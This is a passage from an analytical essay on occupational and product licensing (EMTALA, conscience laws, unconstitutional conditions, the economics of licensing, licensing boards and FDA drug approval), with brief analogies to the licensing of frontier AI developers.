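The duty ends when the patient is stable. Like the innkeeper, the hospital must use the capacity it has but need not add to it, and EMTALA does not require it to open an emergency department. Doctors responsible for an emergency patient, including on-call specialists who fail to appear, can also face penalties. According to Mondaq's *EMTALA, Abortion Restrictions, And Potential Increased Enforcement*, fines can now reach $136,886 for each violation, and the government can exclude a doctor from Medicare for repeated or flagrant violations. A doctor with the same licence who works only in a private office does not have this duty.

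Congress thus attached the duty to federal money. Few hospitals can do without Medicare, so the law covers nearly all of them, but the rest are free to leave. HealthDay's *A 40-Year-Old Law Requires ERs To Treat Everyone* (2026) describes an investigation by the news outlet STAT into Nutex Health, which runs 27 hospitals in 12 states and declines Medicare at most of them. One man with chest pain said that staff at a Nutex hospital told him he could not be seen without paying. He drove to another hospital, where doctors found heart failure and a minor heart attack. Nutex denies turning away anyone in danger of dying and says its records do not support the patients' accounts. EMTALA does not apply at a hospital that has declined Medicare, but a state could close that gap by imposing the duty on every hospital directly, as Texas did in 1985.

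### Refusing a person and refusing an act

American law has restricted practitioners from refusing to serve a particular person, but it has often protected those who refuse to do a particular thing for anybody.

Common-law judges once used the duties of innkeepers and carriers against racial exclusion. The legal scholar Joseph Singer, quoted in *Post-Abolition Reconsideration of Common Carrier Law*, found that decisions after 1865 consistently affirmed a right of access regardless of race, until the segregation laws of the 1890s. Modern civil rights statutes protect access more explicitly and also cover doctors. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 lists health-care providers' offices, along with hotels and shops, among the public accommodations that may not discriminate.

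The leading case on that provision is *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998). Sidney Abbott, who had HIV but not yet its most serious symptoms, went to Randon Bragdon, a dentist in Maine. Bragdon found a cavity but refused to fill it in his office because of her infection. He offered to do the work at a hospital, where she would have had to pay for the use of the facilities. The Supreme Court held that her infection was a disability under the Act. The Act allows a refusal if treating the patient would directly threaten the health of others, but the Court required objective medical evidence of that threat and held that a dentist's sincere belief was not enough. It sent the case back for another look at the evidence, and the appeals court again ruled for Abbott. Because Bragdon filled cavities for other people, the case concerned his refusal to treat a particular patient rather than a refusal to offer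 a procedure.

Conscience laws mostly protect people who refuse to perform certain acts. Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, in 1973. The Supreme Court had just recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and a federal court in Montana had earlier ordered a Catholic hospital to allow a sterilisation. Under the amendments, courts and officials may not treat the receipt of certain federal health funds as a reason to make people perform abortions or sterilisations against their religious beliefs or moral convictions, or to make hospitals that object provide their facilities. Thirteen years later, Congress did use Medicare money to impose duties on hospitals, through EMTALA. The amendments also protect staff from being punished by their employers for performing these procedures.

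The main objection to such laws is that patients may go without lawful care, or never learn that it exists. Parsi cites a 2007 study by Farr Curlin and colleagues, who estimated that about 40 million Americans had doctors who saw no obligation to discuss treatments they found morally objectionable, and that nearly 100 million had doctors who saw no obligation to refer patients elsewhere for them. These estimates are based on doctors' stated beliefs and do not measure how many patients went untreated. Some professional organisations let doctors opt out of a procedure if they refer the patient to someone who will perform it. That works where another doctor is within reach, though some objectors regard a referral as taking part in the act.

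EMTALA has produced a similar dispute, except that here the state forbids the act. The statute requires hospitals to stabilise patients but does not list the treatments they must provide. In 2022 the Biden administration told hospitals that they had to provide an abortion when a doctor judged it necessary to stabilise a patient, even in states that banned it. A federal appeals court ruled the guidance unlawful in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew it in June 2025. According to Mondaq, a rule proposed in July 2026 may lead to more enforcement against hospitals that violate state abortion restrictions. Everyone in this dispute accepts that the hospital must receive the patient, but they disagree about what it must or may do for her.

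Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a practitioner is refusing a procedure or a patient. In *North Coast Women's Care Medical Group v. Superior Court* (2008), doctors in California cited their religious beliefs when they refused to inseminate a lesbian patient, although their clinic offered the procedure to others. The state's supreme court held that their beliefs did not exempt them from its anti-discrimination law. It said they could comply by offering the procedure to no one, or by making sure that a colleague without the objection performed it.

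The same distinction applies to an AI developer's terms of use. A company that forbids every customer to use its model for choosing military targets refuses an act. If it forbids only the defence ministry to do this, it refuses a particular customer. But only armed forces have much use for military targeting, so even a rule that applies to everyone affects almost nobody else. The law on common carriers suggests that such a rule could still be legitimate. According to EBSCO, the Supreme Court in *Parrot v. Wells Fargo* (1872) made an exception to the duty to serve for dangerous cargo, which concerns what the customer wants carried rather than who the customer is.

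### A billing rule in the medical licence

A state can also make a rule a condition of the licence. Massachusetts did this in 1985 to prevent "balance billing", in which a doctor charges a Medicare patient more than the amount the programme considers reasonable. The state told its medical board to grant or renew a doctor's registration only if the doctor promised not to balance bill. Doctors who broke the promise faced penalties ranging from a reprimand to the loss of their licence.

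In *Massachusetts Medical Society v. Dukakis* (1987), the state medical society, the AMA and one doctor challenged the law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in an opinion by Judge Breyer. The challengers argued mainly that Congress had given doctors a right to balance bill. Breyer found that Congress had merely left the practice alone, so states could forbid it. The challengers also warned that the rule would drive doctors away from Medicare patients, and expert witnesses suggested that 10 to 20 percent of those who had treated such patients might stop. Breyer was not persuaded, because 99 percent of the state's doctors already belonged to Blue Shield, an insurance plan with the same rule.

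The doctors also argued that a promise about fees has no bearing on fitness to practise medicine. The Supreme Court had said in 1957 that any qualification for a licence to practise law must have a rational connection with the applicant's fitness, which resembles Justice Field's requirement in *Dent* that conditions be appropriate to the calling. Breyer answered that the promise "simply amounts to a rule", and that a state may reasonably regard a doctor who seriously breaks its rules as unfit.

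That answer gives a state wide discretion. If breaking a valid rule can make someone unfit, almost any valid rule can become a condition of the licence, and the fitness requirement does little to limit the state. Richards (1999), in *The Police Power and the Regulation of Medical Practice*, found that courts have sided with the state in almost all cases about the extent of its health and safety powers. The real limit in *Dukakis* was whether Massachusetts could have imposed the rule directly, and it could. Making the rule a licence condition mainly increased the penalty for breaking it.

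*Dukakis* is much weaker authority for requiring anyone to work. The promise applied only to a doctor who "agrees to treat" a Medicare patient, so a doctor who disliked the price could decline the patient and keep the licence. Breyer also thought a state would be careful with such rules because its doctors could move to another state. A national licence would protect companies less, since one that objected to the conditions would have to leave the country or the business.

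### The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permission or benefit, even one it could have refused them. The power to forbid an activity therefore does not let a government allow it on any terms it likes. Courts have not applied the doctrine consistently, and the outcome depends heavily on which right is involved.

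The closest precedent on a compulsory duty to serve is *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926). The company carried citrus fruit in California under a contract with a single customer. The state would let it use the public roads for this business only if it accepted regulation as a common carrier. The Supreme Court held that California could not directly order a private carrier to become a common carrier, and so could not require it to become one as a condition of using the roads.

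*Frost* offers less protection now than it seems to, because it protected a form of economic liberty, and since the late 1930s the Court has upheld most economic regulation that has any rational basis. Even in 1932, in *Stephenson v. Binford*, the Court let Texas require permits and minimum rates for carriers working under private contracts, partly because the law did not turn them into common carriers.

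The Supreme Court has protected other rights more strongly. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Court held that a condition of this kind must serve the same purpose that would justify refusing the permit. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court held that this probably violated the clinics' freedom of speech, and that a state could not reduce the protection for speech by requiring a licence.

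Under these precedents, courts would probably uphold a condition that a licensed AI developer protect its models from theft, as they upheld the billing rule. A condition that it train a model for the armed forces would be closer to *Frost*, but the company would still have to name a right it was giving up. It might argue that deciding what a model will say is a form of speech, a question courts have not settled. It might instead claim that the government was taking its property, but the usual remedy for that is payment, and the armed forces would presumably be paying already. The company's position would be weaker still if Congress could validly order the same work directly, for instance under the Defense Production Act, because the condition would then take away no right the company had.

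## What occupational licensing did to quality, price and supply

Courts rarely ask a legislature to prove that a licence does any good, but economists have studied the question since the 1940s. About one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds an occupational licence, including barbers and truck drivers as well as doctors (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*). A licence that keeps people out of an occupation tends to raise prices, and economists disagree about whether customers get enough extra quality in return.

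### Friedman and Arrow on medicine

In *Incomes in the Five Professions*, Friedman and Kuznets (1954; book first published 1945) asked why some professions paid better than others. Part of the answer was the cost of training, which kept young people without enough money out of the more expensive professions. But doctors earned about a third more than dentists, and longer training seemed to account for only about half of that gap. Friedman and Kuznets attributed much of the rest to barriers to entering medicine.

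Milton Friedman proposed abolishing the medical licence in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that doctors would always have more influence over licensing than patients, because a doctor's whole income depends on the rules and a patient thinks about them only occasionally. Doctors would use that influence to limit their own numbers. Some patients would then go without care or turn to someone less competent, so the care people received could get worse even as the average licensed doctor improved. Friedman preferred certification, and he expected hospitals and group practices to vet their doctors to protect their reputations.

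He accepted that harm to third parties was a better argument for a licence, and gave the example of an incompetent doctor who starts an epidemic. But he thought bad treatment mostly hurt the patient who had agreed to it.

Kenneth Arrow defended licensing, with reservations, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). People cannot predict when they will fall ill, cannot try a treatment before buying it, and often cannot tell afterwards whether it worked. They also know that the doctor knows much more than they do. Arrow thought strict entry requirements existed mainly to reduce this uncertainty, which he found more plausible than a conspiracy to raise doctors' incomes. He conceded that the requirements restricted supply, and that a single high standard left little room for simpler, cheaper care.

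Much of the disagreement is about what patients can do with information. A certificate is useful to patients who can weigh it against the price and shop around, but much less useful to those who are in severe pain or don't know how much worse an uncertified doctor is likely to be.

### A worked example of a minimum standard

Arrow's argument became more precise after *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) showed how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Akerlof's example was used cars. The version below uses his assumptions with rounder numbers.

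Suppose sellers' quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A seller of quality q will not work for less than q, because they could earn that much elsewhere. Buyers value the service at 1.5q, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell sellers apart, so they will pay only 1.5 times the average quality on offer.

At a price of 60, only sellers with a quality of 60 or less will offer their services, so the average quality is 30 and buyers will pay only 45. At 45, sellers with a quality above 45 drop out, the average falls to 22.5, and buyers will pay less than 34. The same happens at any starting price, so trade collapses completely.

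Now suppose the state forbids anyone with a quality below 20 to work. At a price p, the sellers on offer range from 20 to p, and their average quality is (20 + p)/2. Buyers will pay 1.5 times that, which equals p when p is 60. At that price 40 percent of all sellers work. Other floors give different results, assuming that there are more buyers than sellers:

| Minimum quality | Price | Share of sellers who work | Share of the possible gains from trade |
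|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 60 | 40% | 32% |
| 33.3 | 100 | 67% | 89% |
| 80 | 135 | 20% | 36% |

The gain from a sale is the difference between what the service is worth to the buyer and what the seller could have earned elsewhere. The last column compares the sum of these gains with what it would be if buyers could see quality perfectly. A floor of 33.3 produces the largest total gain because it is the lowest floor that keeps every seller above it in the market. A higher floor only removes sellers whom buyers would have been glad to hire.

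In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality can deteriorate in this way in many kinds of market, and that a minimum standard helps in some of them. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example, a seller of quality 90 gains from a higher floor, earning 10 more than their alternative when the floor is 33.3 and 45 more when it is 80. They would prefer a floor of 90, which would remove nine-tenths of the competition.

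Certification can do better than a licence here. If the state issued a higher certificate at 33.3 and a lower one at 11.1, sellers with the higher certificate would charge 100 and those with only the lower one would charge 33.3. About 89 percent of sellers would work, and the state would not need to ban anyone. Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better even where licensing helps, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist. The example assumes that buyers understand both certificates, which Arrow doubted.

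Leland's results also depend on his assumption about what better sellers could earn elsewhere. Metzger changed that assumption in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and found that several of Leland's conclusions no longer held, including that licensing would always be desirable under certain conditions. He still agreed that a minimum standard could help or harm, depending on the market.

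Occupational licensing boards usually check training because they cannot observe quality directly. Carl Shapiro modelled this in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986). In his model, training lowers the cost of doing good work, but a trained practitioner can still choose to do bad work, and customers learn about it only later through reputation. Compulsory training can raise average quality, and it benefits customers who want high-quality work by making that work cheaper to supply. It hurts poorer customers who would have been satisfied with basic work at a low price, because that option disappears.

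### Midwives and maternal deaths

The clearest evidence that a licence can save lives comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied this period because most American women then gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife. In a modern hospital, a patient's survival depends on many specialists, so the effect of licensing one of them is hard to isolate. Pregnancy and childbirth killed about 650 women for every 100,000 live births in the states and years they studied. Childbed fever, an infection that attendants could carry from one patient to another, caused 38 percent of these deaths.

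Twenty-two states introduced midwife licensing between 1900 and 1940. For each state with enough data, Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths after its law with the change over the same years in states without one. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if all the benefit went to their patients, deaths among them fell by about 18 percent.

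States that licensed midwives might also have been learning about hygiene faster than other states, which could have reduced maternal deaths even without the laws. Anderson and colleagues therefore looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced, and found that they did not change with the laws. Maternal deaths also did not begin to fall noticeably in the year before a law took effect. Deaths attributed to the most likely alternative causes, such as kidney disease, did not show the matching rise that would be expected if attendants had hidden maternal deaths by blaming another disease. City records from 1900 to 1917 showed a similar reduction in maternal deaths, 6.7 percent, after adjusting for each city's existing trend. Without that adjustment the reduction was about 20 percent, so the city estimate is much less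 certain.

The requirements varied greatly. Mississippi judged midwives on character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no examination, while California required a diploma from a recognised school and an examination. Many states also controlled what licensed midwives could do. Several prohibited forceps and drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required midwives to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. The study measures the combined effect of these rules, so we can't tell how many lives licensing saved by excluding bad midwives and how many by changing how the others worked.

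Doctors had campaigned for these laws by blaming midwives for childbed fever. Yet several studies from the time found that women attended by doctors died more often than women attended by trained midwives. This was probably partly because doctors used forceps too freely and came to births from patients with infectious diseases. The laws still seem to have helped, even though doctors were self-interested and partly wrong to blame midwives.

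The evidence is weaker for the laws that licensed doctors themselves. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim, who compared death rates with the strictness of each state's physician licensing. Stricter states had fewer maternal deaths, but the study used data from only two years, 1920 and 1930, and almost any other change between them could explain the result. Law and Kim put more weight on a similar result for appendicitis, because appendicitis occurs more or less at random. That result suggests but doesn't establish that the medical laws of the previous decades made patients healthier.

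### Stricter rules and wider permissions

Most later studies measure what happens when a state tightens existing rules, and they have generally found higher prices and little or no gain in quality. In a study published in 2000, for example, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the teeth of US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with strict licensing for dentists had no better teeth than those from lenient states, although basic dental work appeared to cost more in the strict states.

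Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many common conditions. States differ on which tasks they may perform and whether a doctor must supervise them, so researchers can compare the effects of stricter and looser rules. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs with states that reserved this for doctors. The restriction raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, raised doctors' wages and lowered those of nurse practitioners. It had no detected effect on infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums, but both are crude measures of a check-up's quality. Infant deaths, for example, very rarely depend on who examined the child at a routine visit.

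A more direct comparison, however, favored doctors. David Chan and Yiqun Chen, in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where the staff on duty largely determined whether a patient saw a doctor or a nurse practitioner. Patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11 percent longer and were 20 percent more likely to have a preventable hospital admission within 30 days. The gap was larger for complicated cases. These results are compatible with the earlier findings if nurse practitioners do simple work as well as doctors but harder work less well. A rule that treats all of the work alike would then be wrong for some patients.

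Licensing reduces supply compared with an open market, but it can increase supply compared with a ban or with uncertainty about what is legal. For example, *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes* (Kiser, 2024) found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses.

Midwife licensing may also have done so much better than most later reforms because, before it, anyone could deliver babies for money, including people who did not know to wash their hands. A basic first requirement can remove the worst practice cheaply. Adding another year of training for people who already have several is likely to achieve less and cost more.

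### When states disagree about an occupation

Many occupations need a licence in some American states but not in others. Opticians who dispense glasses, for example, need one in 21 of the 50 states. Kleiner and Soltas used such differences to estimate the effects of licensing across a wide range of jobs. They used a national household survey, which has asked about licences since 2015, to calculate the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state. They then compared that share with pay, hours and employment, after adjusting for states that license more of everything and occupations that pay more everywhere.

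Licensing all workers in an occupation, rather than none, raised hourly pay by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent, but reduced employment by 29 percent. Young people also started work in the occupation about a year later, a substantial cost even when the training is free.

The fall in employment is the least stable of these figures. Two other methods gave a fall of about 25 percent. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall shrank to about 8 percent and might have been due to chance. The pay increase hardly changed in any of these checks.

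To judge whether the extra quality was worth it, Kleiner and Soltas used a model of the labour market to infer quality from customers' behaviour, rather than measuring it directly. If licensing makes work better, customers should be willing to pay more for it, and total spending on the occupation should hold up despite the higher price. Spending appeared to fall slightly. They concluded that customers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80 percent of the price increase, and that higher wages repaid workers for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the value that workers and customers together got from the occupation. Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss, though the estimated loss to customers was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

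Trades often support licensing rules even though workers lose from them. Kleiner and Soltas point out that new licensing laws often exempt people who already do the job. Those people get the higher pay without the training, so the losses fall on people who enter later.

The 12 percent figure covers only occupations that some states license and others do not, so it excludes doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated from their data to universally licensed occupations and estimated that licensing raised customers' willingness to pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This extrapolation deserves much less confidence, but it does suggest that states have tended to license the jobs where licensing helps most.

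### Home repairs bought online

Customers on an online platform can read reviews, which the patients Arrow described could not. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied more than a million requests for work such as plumbing and painting on a US platform where tradespeople compete by sending quotes. When a tradesperson uploaded a licence, the platform checked it and then displayed a badge, typically about six days after the upload. The delay was unrelated to the tradesperson's quality, so the researchers could compare the same person just before and just after the badge appeared.

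The licence badge made no detectable difference to the chance of getting hired, whereas a first customer review produced an immediate jump. In a separate national survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1 percent named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Some respondents may have assumed that everyone had a licence. Only 61 percent were sure that the person they hired was licensed, and most of those found out when they signed the contract. The published version of the study, Farronato and colleagues (2024), also reports some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

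Customers who ignored licences could still benefit from them if the law had already removed the bad tradespeople. Farronato and colleagues therefore compared states with stricter and looser requirements for the same trade. A typical increase in strictness was roughly the difference between the rules for pest controllers in Oregon, who pass two exams and pay $206, and those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who also need five years of experience and pay $737. An increase of that size reduced the number of quotes by about 2 percent and raised the price paid by about 3 percent overall, and by more than a fifth for jobs likely to cost more than $1,000. Customers in stricter states were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the platform again.

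Five-star reviews are a poor guide to some of the dangers that licensing is supposed to prevent. A customer can judge whether a roofer was polite and whether the rain stays out, but may not learn for years that the roof is unsafe. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their data might miss very rare but very costly mistakes. They also left out state and trade combinations with no state licensing rules, so their price and quality results concern stricter licensing and don't show what would happen if a state abolished a licence.

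### Boards run by the people they license

The economist George Stigler turned Friedman's suspicion into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense.

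The nineteenth-century medical campaigns fit this theory fairly well. Jerome Cochran, whose Alabama medical association gained control of entry to the profession, told its members that its main object was "not the cultivation of the science and art of medicine". Hamowy recounts that he wanted them to see it as a medical legislature that would govern the profession. But the midwife laws suggest that capture doesn't prove that licensing failed. It is also unclear how well capture explains which occupations a state licenses today. Kleiner and Soltas considered the research on local political power limited and partly outdated.

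Practitioners still control most boards. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth counted 1,790 occupational licensing boards and found that statutes required 85 percent of them to have a majority of members from the licensed profession. States do this partly because practitioners know the work and will often serve for little pay. But it also lets practitioners decide how hard it is for new competitors to enter their occupation.

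The same people decide whether to punish a colleague, and they use that power sparingly. In 2011 Public Citizen, a consumer group, examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to treat patients there, and found that state medical boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. Some of those cases may not have justified action against a licence, but hospitals do not usually restrict doctors over something trivial.

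Allensworth spent years watching board meetings, mainly in Tennessee, for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She describes boards that were strict with outsiders who wanted to enter the profession and forgiving towards practitioners who had hurt people. Board members could easily picture the colleague in front of them losing a livelihood, but the future patients were not in the room. Boards also tend to depend on complaints, so they miss harm that victims don't notice. If discipline is weak, protecting the public depends almost entirely on the entry examination, which a practitioner may have taken decades earlier.

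*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a board that acted vigorously against competitors. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From about 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth in shopping centres and salons at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices, and few warned of harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 official letters telling the whiteners and others to stop, and some of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The whiteners left the market, although state law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry and the board never asked a court to decide.

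The FTC charged the board with breaking competition law. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal competition law does not apply to a state's own decisions. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Someone who is not a competitor must be able to review and veto the board's decisions. Justice Alito, in dissent, said that the board was plainly a state agency, and that states had put practitioners on such boards since the nineteenth century.

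The ruling still lets states have practitioners on their boards, provided that a disinterested official supervises the board or that practitioners do not control it. But it deals only with the risk that a board will suppress competition. A board that fails to discipline a colleague who harms patients does not normally break competition law.

### Harms that are common enough to count

Researchers could measure these effects because the same events happened many times. Anderson and colleagues had nearly 1,300 annual state records covering millions of births, and Kleiner and Soltas had about 20,000 combinations of state and occupation. In both cases, some states required a licence and others did not, so the researchers could compare them. Most practitioners were individuals or small businesses, so no single one could noticeably change the result.

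The harms were also frequent, and they mostly fell on customers or patients. Kleiner and Soltas had to assume that nobody else was affected, because a customer's willingness to pay does not include harm to strangers. In their example, a careless construction worker may injure someone walking past. The client has less reason than the passer-by to pay for safety, so a licence might be justified even if clients never valued it.

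Frontier AI development differs on each of these points. There are only a few developers, and a national law would apply to all of them at once, leaving no unlicensed group to compare them with. The worst accidents that supporters of licensing want to prevent would be rare, and many of the victims would not be the developer's customers. None of these studies measured this kind of harm, which resembles Friedman's example of a doctor who starts an epidemic.

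## Licensing drugs, reactors and aircraft since 1938

Licensing doctors does not protect patients from a poisonous medicine. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already prescribed for throat infections. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI models, the company's laboratory had tested the product only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

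In 1938 Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. It put civil aviation under a new federal authority the same year, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to run nuclear reactors under licence. Governments still licensed doctors, pilots and reactor operators, but they now examined the product or the plant as well. Unlike a bad doctor, who harms his own patients, a bad drug formula or aircraft design can kill people all over the country before anyone identifies the cause.

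### Who has to prove that a drug works

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, the government usually had to wait until a product was on sale and then prove in court that it was adulterated or mislabelled. The 1938 Act required manufacturers to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug, with evidence that it was safe for its stated use. The drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180. Seidman, in the 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, points out that the FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, and that almost nobody supervised the tests on people.

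Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, showed how loose those tests were. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market because she thought the evidence inadequate. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research, and about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. The doctors gave them to some 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and had no legal duty to tell patients the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten babies born with deformities as a result.

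The 1962 amendments to the Act required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected. It also had to send the FDA its plan before testing a drug on people. Today it may start testing 30 days after filing the plan unless the FDA orders a halt. Permission to test therefore resembles a notice-of-intent permit, while permission to sell requires a specific decision by the FDA.

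Human testing normally has three phases:

- In phase 1, between 20 and 80 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and look for side effects.
- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it, to see whether it seems to help.
- In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients take part, usually in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment.

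The company can abandon the drug at any point, and many companies do because the required proof is expensive. Seidman reports that the manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for one drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and the manufacturer may advertise it only for those. Doctors may still prescribe it "off label", for a purpose the FDA has never examined, because the FDA regulates the sale of drugs and leaves medical practice to the states. Seidman considers this system almost all-or-nothing, because a drug is either off the market or available with hardly any control over how doctors use it.

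After approving a drug, the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw its approval. *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics* found that the FDA approved 1,310 new drugs between 1980 and 2021. By the end of that period, 210 had left the market, only 38 of them for safety reasons. That is a low rate of safety withdrawals, although slow detection of harm would also keep it low.

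### Peltzman's missing drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what patients lost through the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The decline had begun before the law changed. The number fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, so Peltzman had to estimate what would have happened anyway. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs on the market, and that this stock grows with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. His data for 1948 to 1962 gave roughly this relation:

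new drugs in a year = 0.67 × (stock wanted − existing stock)

The equation accounted for nearly all of the fall before 1962. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than appeared. The forecast rests on only fifteen years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 and 48% fewer in 1966–71.

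Fewer new drugs would be a loss only if the missing ones were useful. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, demand for those drugs would have fallen as doctors gained experience, but it hardly fell over four years. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that less waste saved about $100 million a year, while fewer drugs and less information cost $300–400 million and weaker price competition cost $50 million. Peltzman compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

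This argument depends on doctors being able to learn from experience whether a drug works. Seidman doubts that they generally can without large controlled experiments, and if he is right, steady demand is weak evidence that a drug works. Peltzman also checked evaluations published by the American Medical Association. On a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of the 80 drugs it evaluated from 1960–62 were doubtful or no better than cheaper ones, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He thought this difference could be due to chance, and estimated that waste had fallen only in proportion to the total value of new drugs.

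But Peltzman's sample left out products that combined existing ingredients, which the association criticised most, and he acknowledged that the omission might matter. The amendments also made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared on safety evidence alone since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of those may have sold poorly, so the review doesn't refute his dollar figures, but the number of ineffective products makes it hard to believe that the market had already removed most useless drugs.

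Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973, largely to rebut Peltzman, an economist. FDA officials told Nelson that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that their criteria for importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of their list of these drugs showed a significant decline. Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman answered that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name.

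The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the FDA's caution. One official had so distrusted the drug companies that the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the bureau's earlier claim that American patients had missed nothing. But practolol, a heart drug that Peltzman had mentioned at the hearings, was found to seriously damage the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

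Critics and defenders still disagree about the 1962 standard. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the birth defects came to light and might well have approved it. *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval* (Craven, 2025) reports the view of the law professor Patricia Zettler and colleagues that patients and doctors could not make informed choices without the evidence the standard produces. Neither side's case depends only on how many drugs reach the market. The amendments probably reduced that number substantially, but Peltzman's estimate of the harm is much less certain.

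### Drugs that nobody had to make

Although the FDA could refuse bad drugs, it could not order companies to develop new ones. Once trials became expensive, this was a problem for people with rare diseases, because a drug with a few thousand buyers might never repay its costs. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of an "orphaned" drug to the years after 1962.

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, normally those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, but does not require them to. When a company is the first to win approval of a drug for a rare disease, the FDA will not approve the same drug from a competitor for that disease for seven years. The Act also offered grants and a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials. Congress later cut the credit to a quarter of the cost.

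According to the FDA, companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, and more than 600 in roughly the first 35 years after it. *Regulations, Open Data and Healthcare Innovation* reports that orphan drugs rose from 17 percent of all FDA approvals in 1984–88 to 31 percent in 2004–08. Some of this growth would have happened anyway as genetics advanced and insurers agreed to pay very high prices, but such a large change soon after the Act suggests that the incentives mattered.

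Antibiotics provide a better test, because only some of them qualified for a later incentive. Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied a law that roughly doubled the period of market exclusivity for certain antibiotics. They found that development of the eligible drugs increased at several stages relative to development of drugs that did not qualify.

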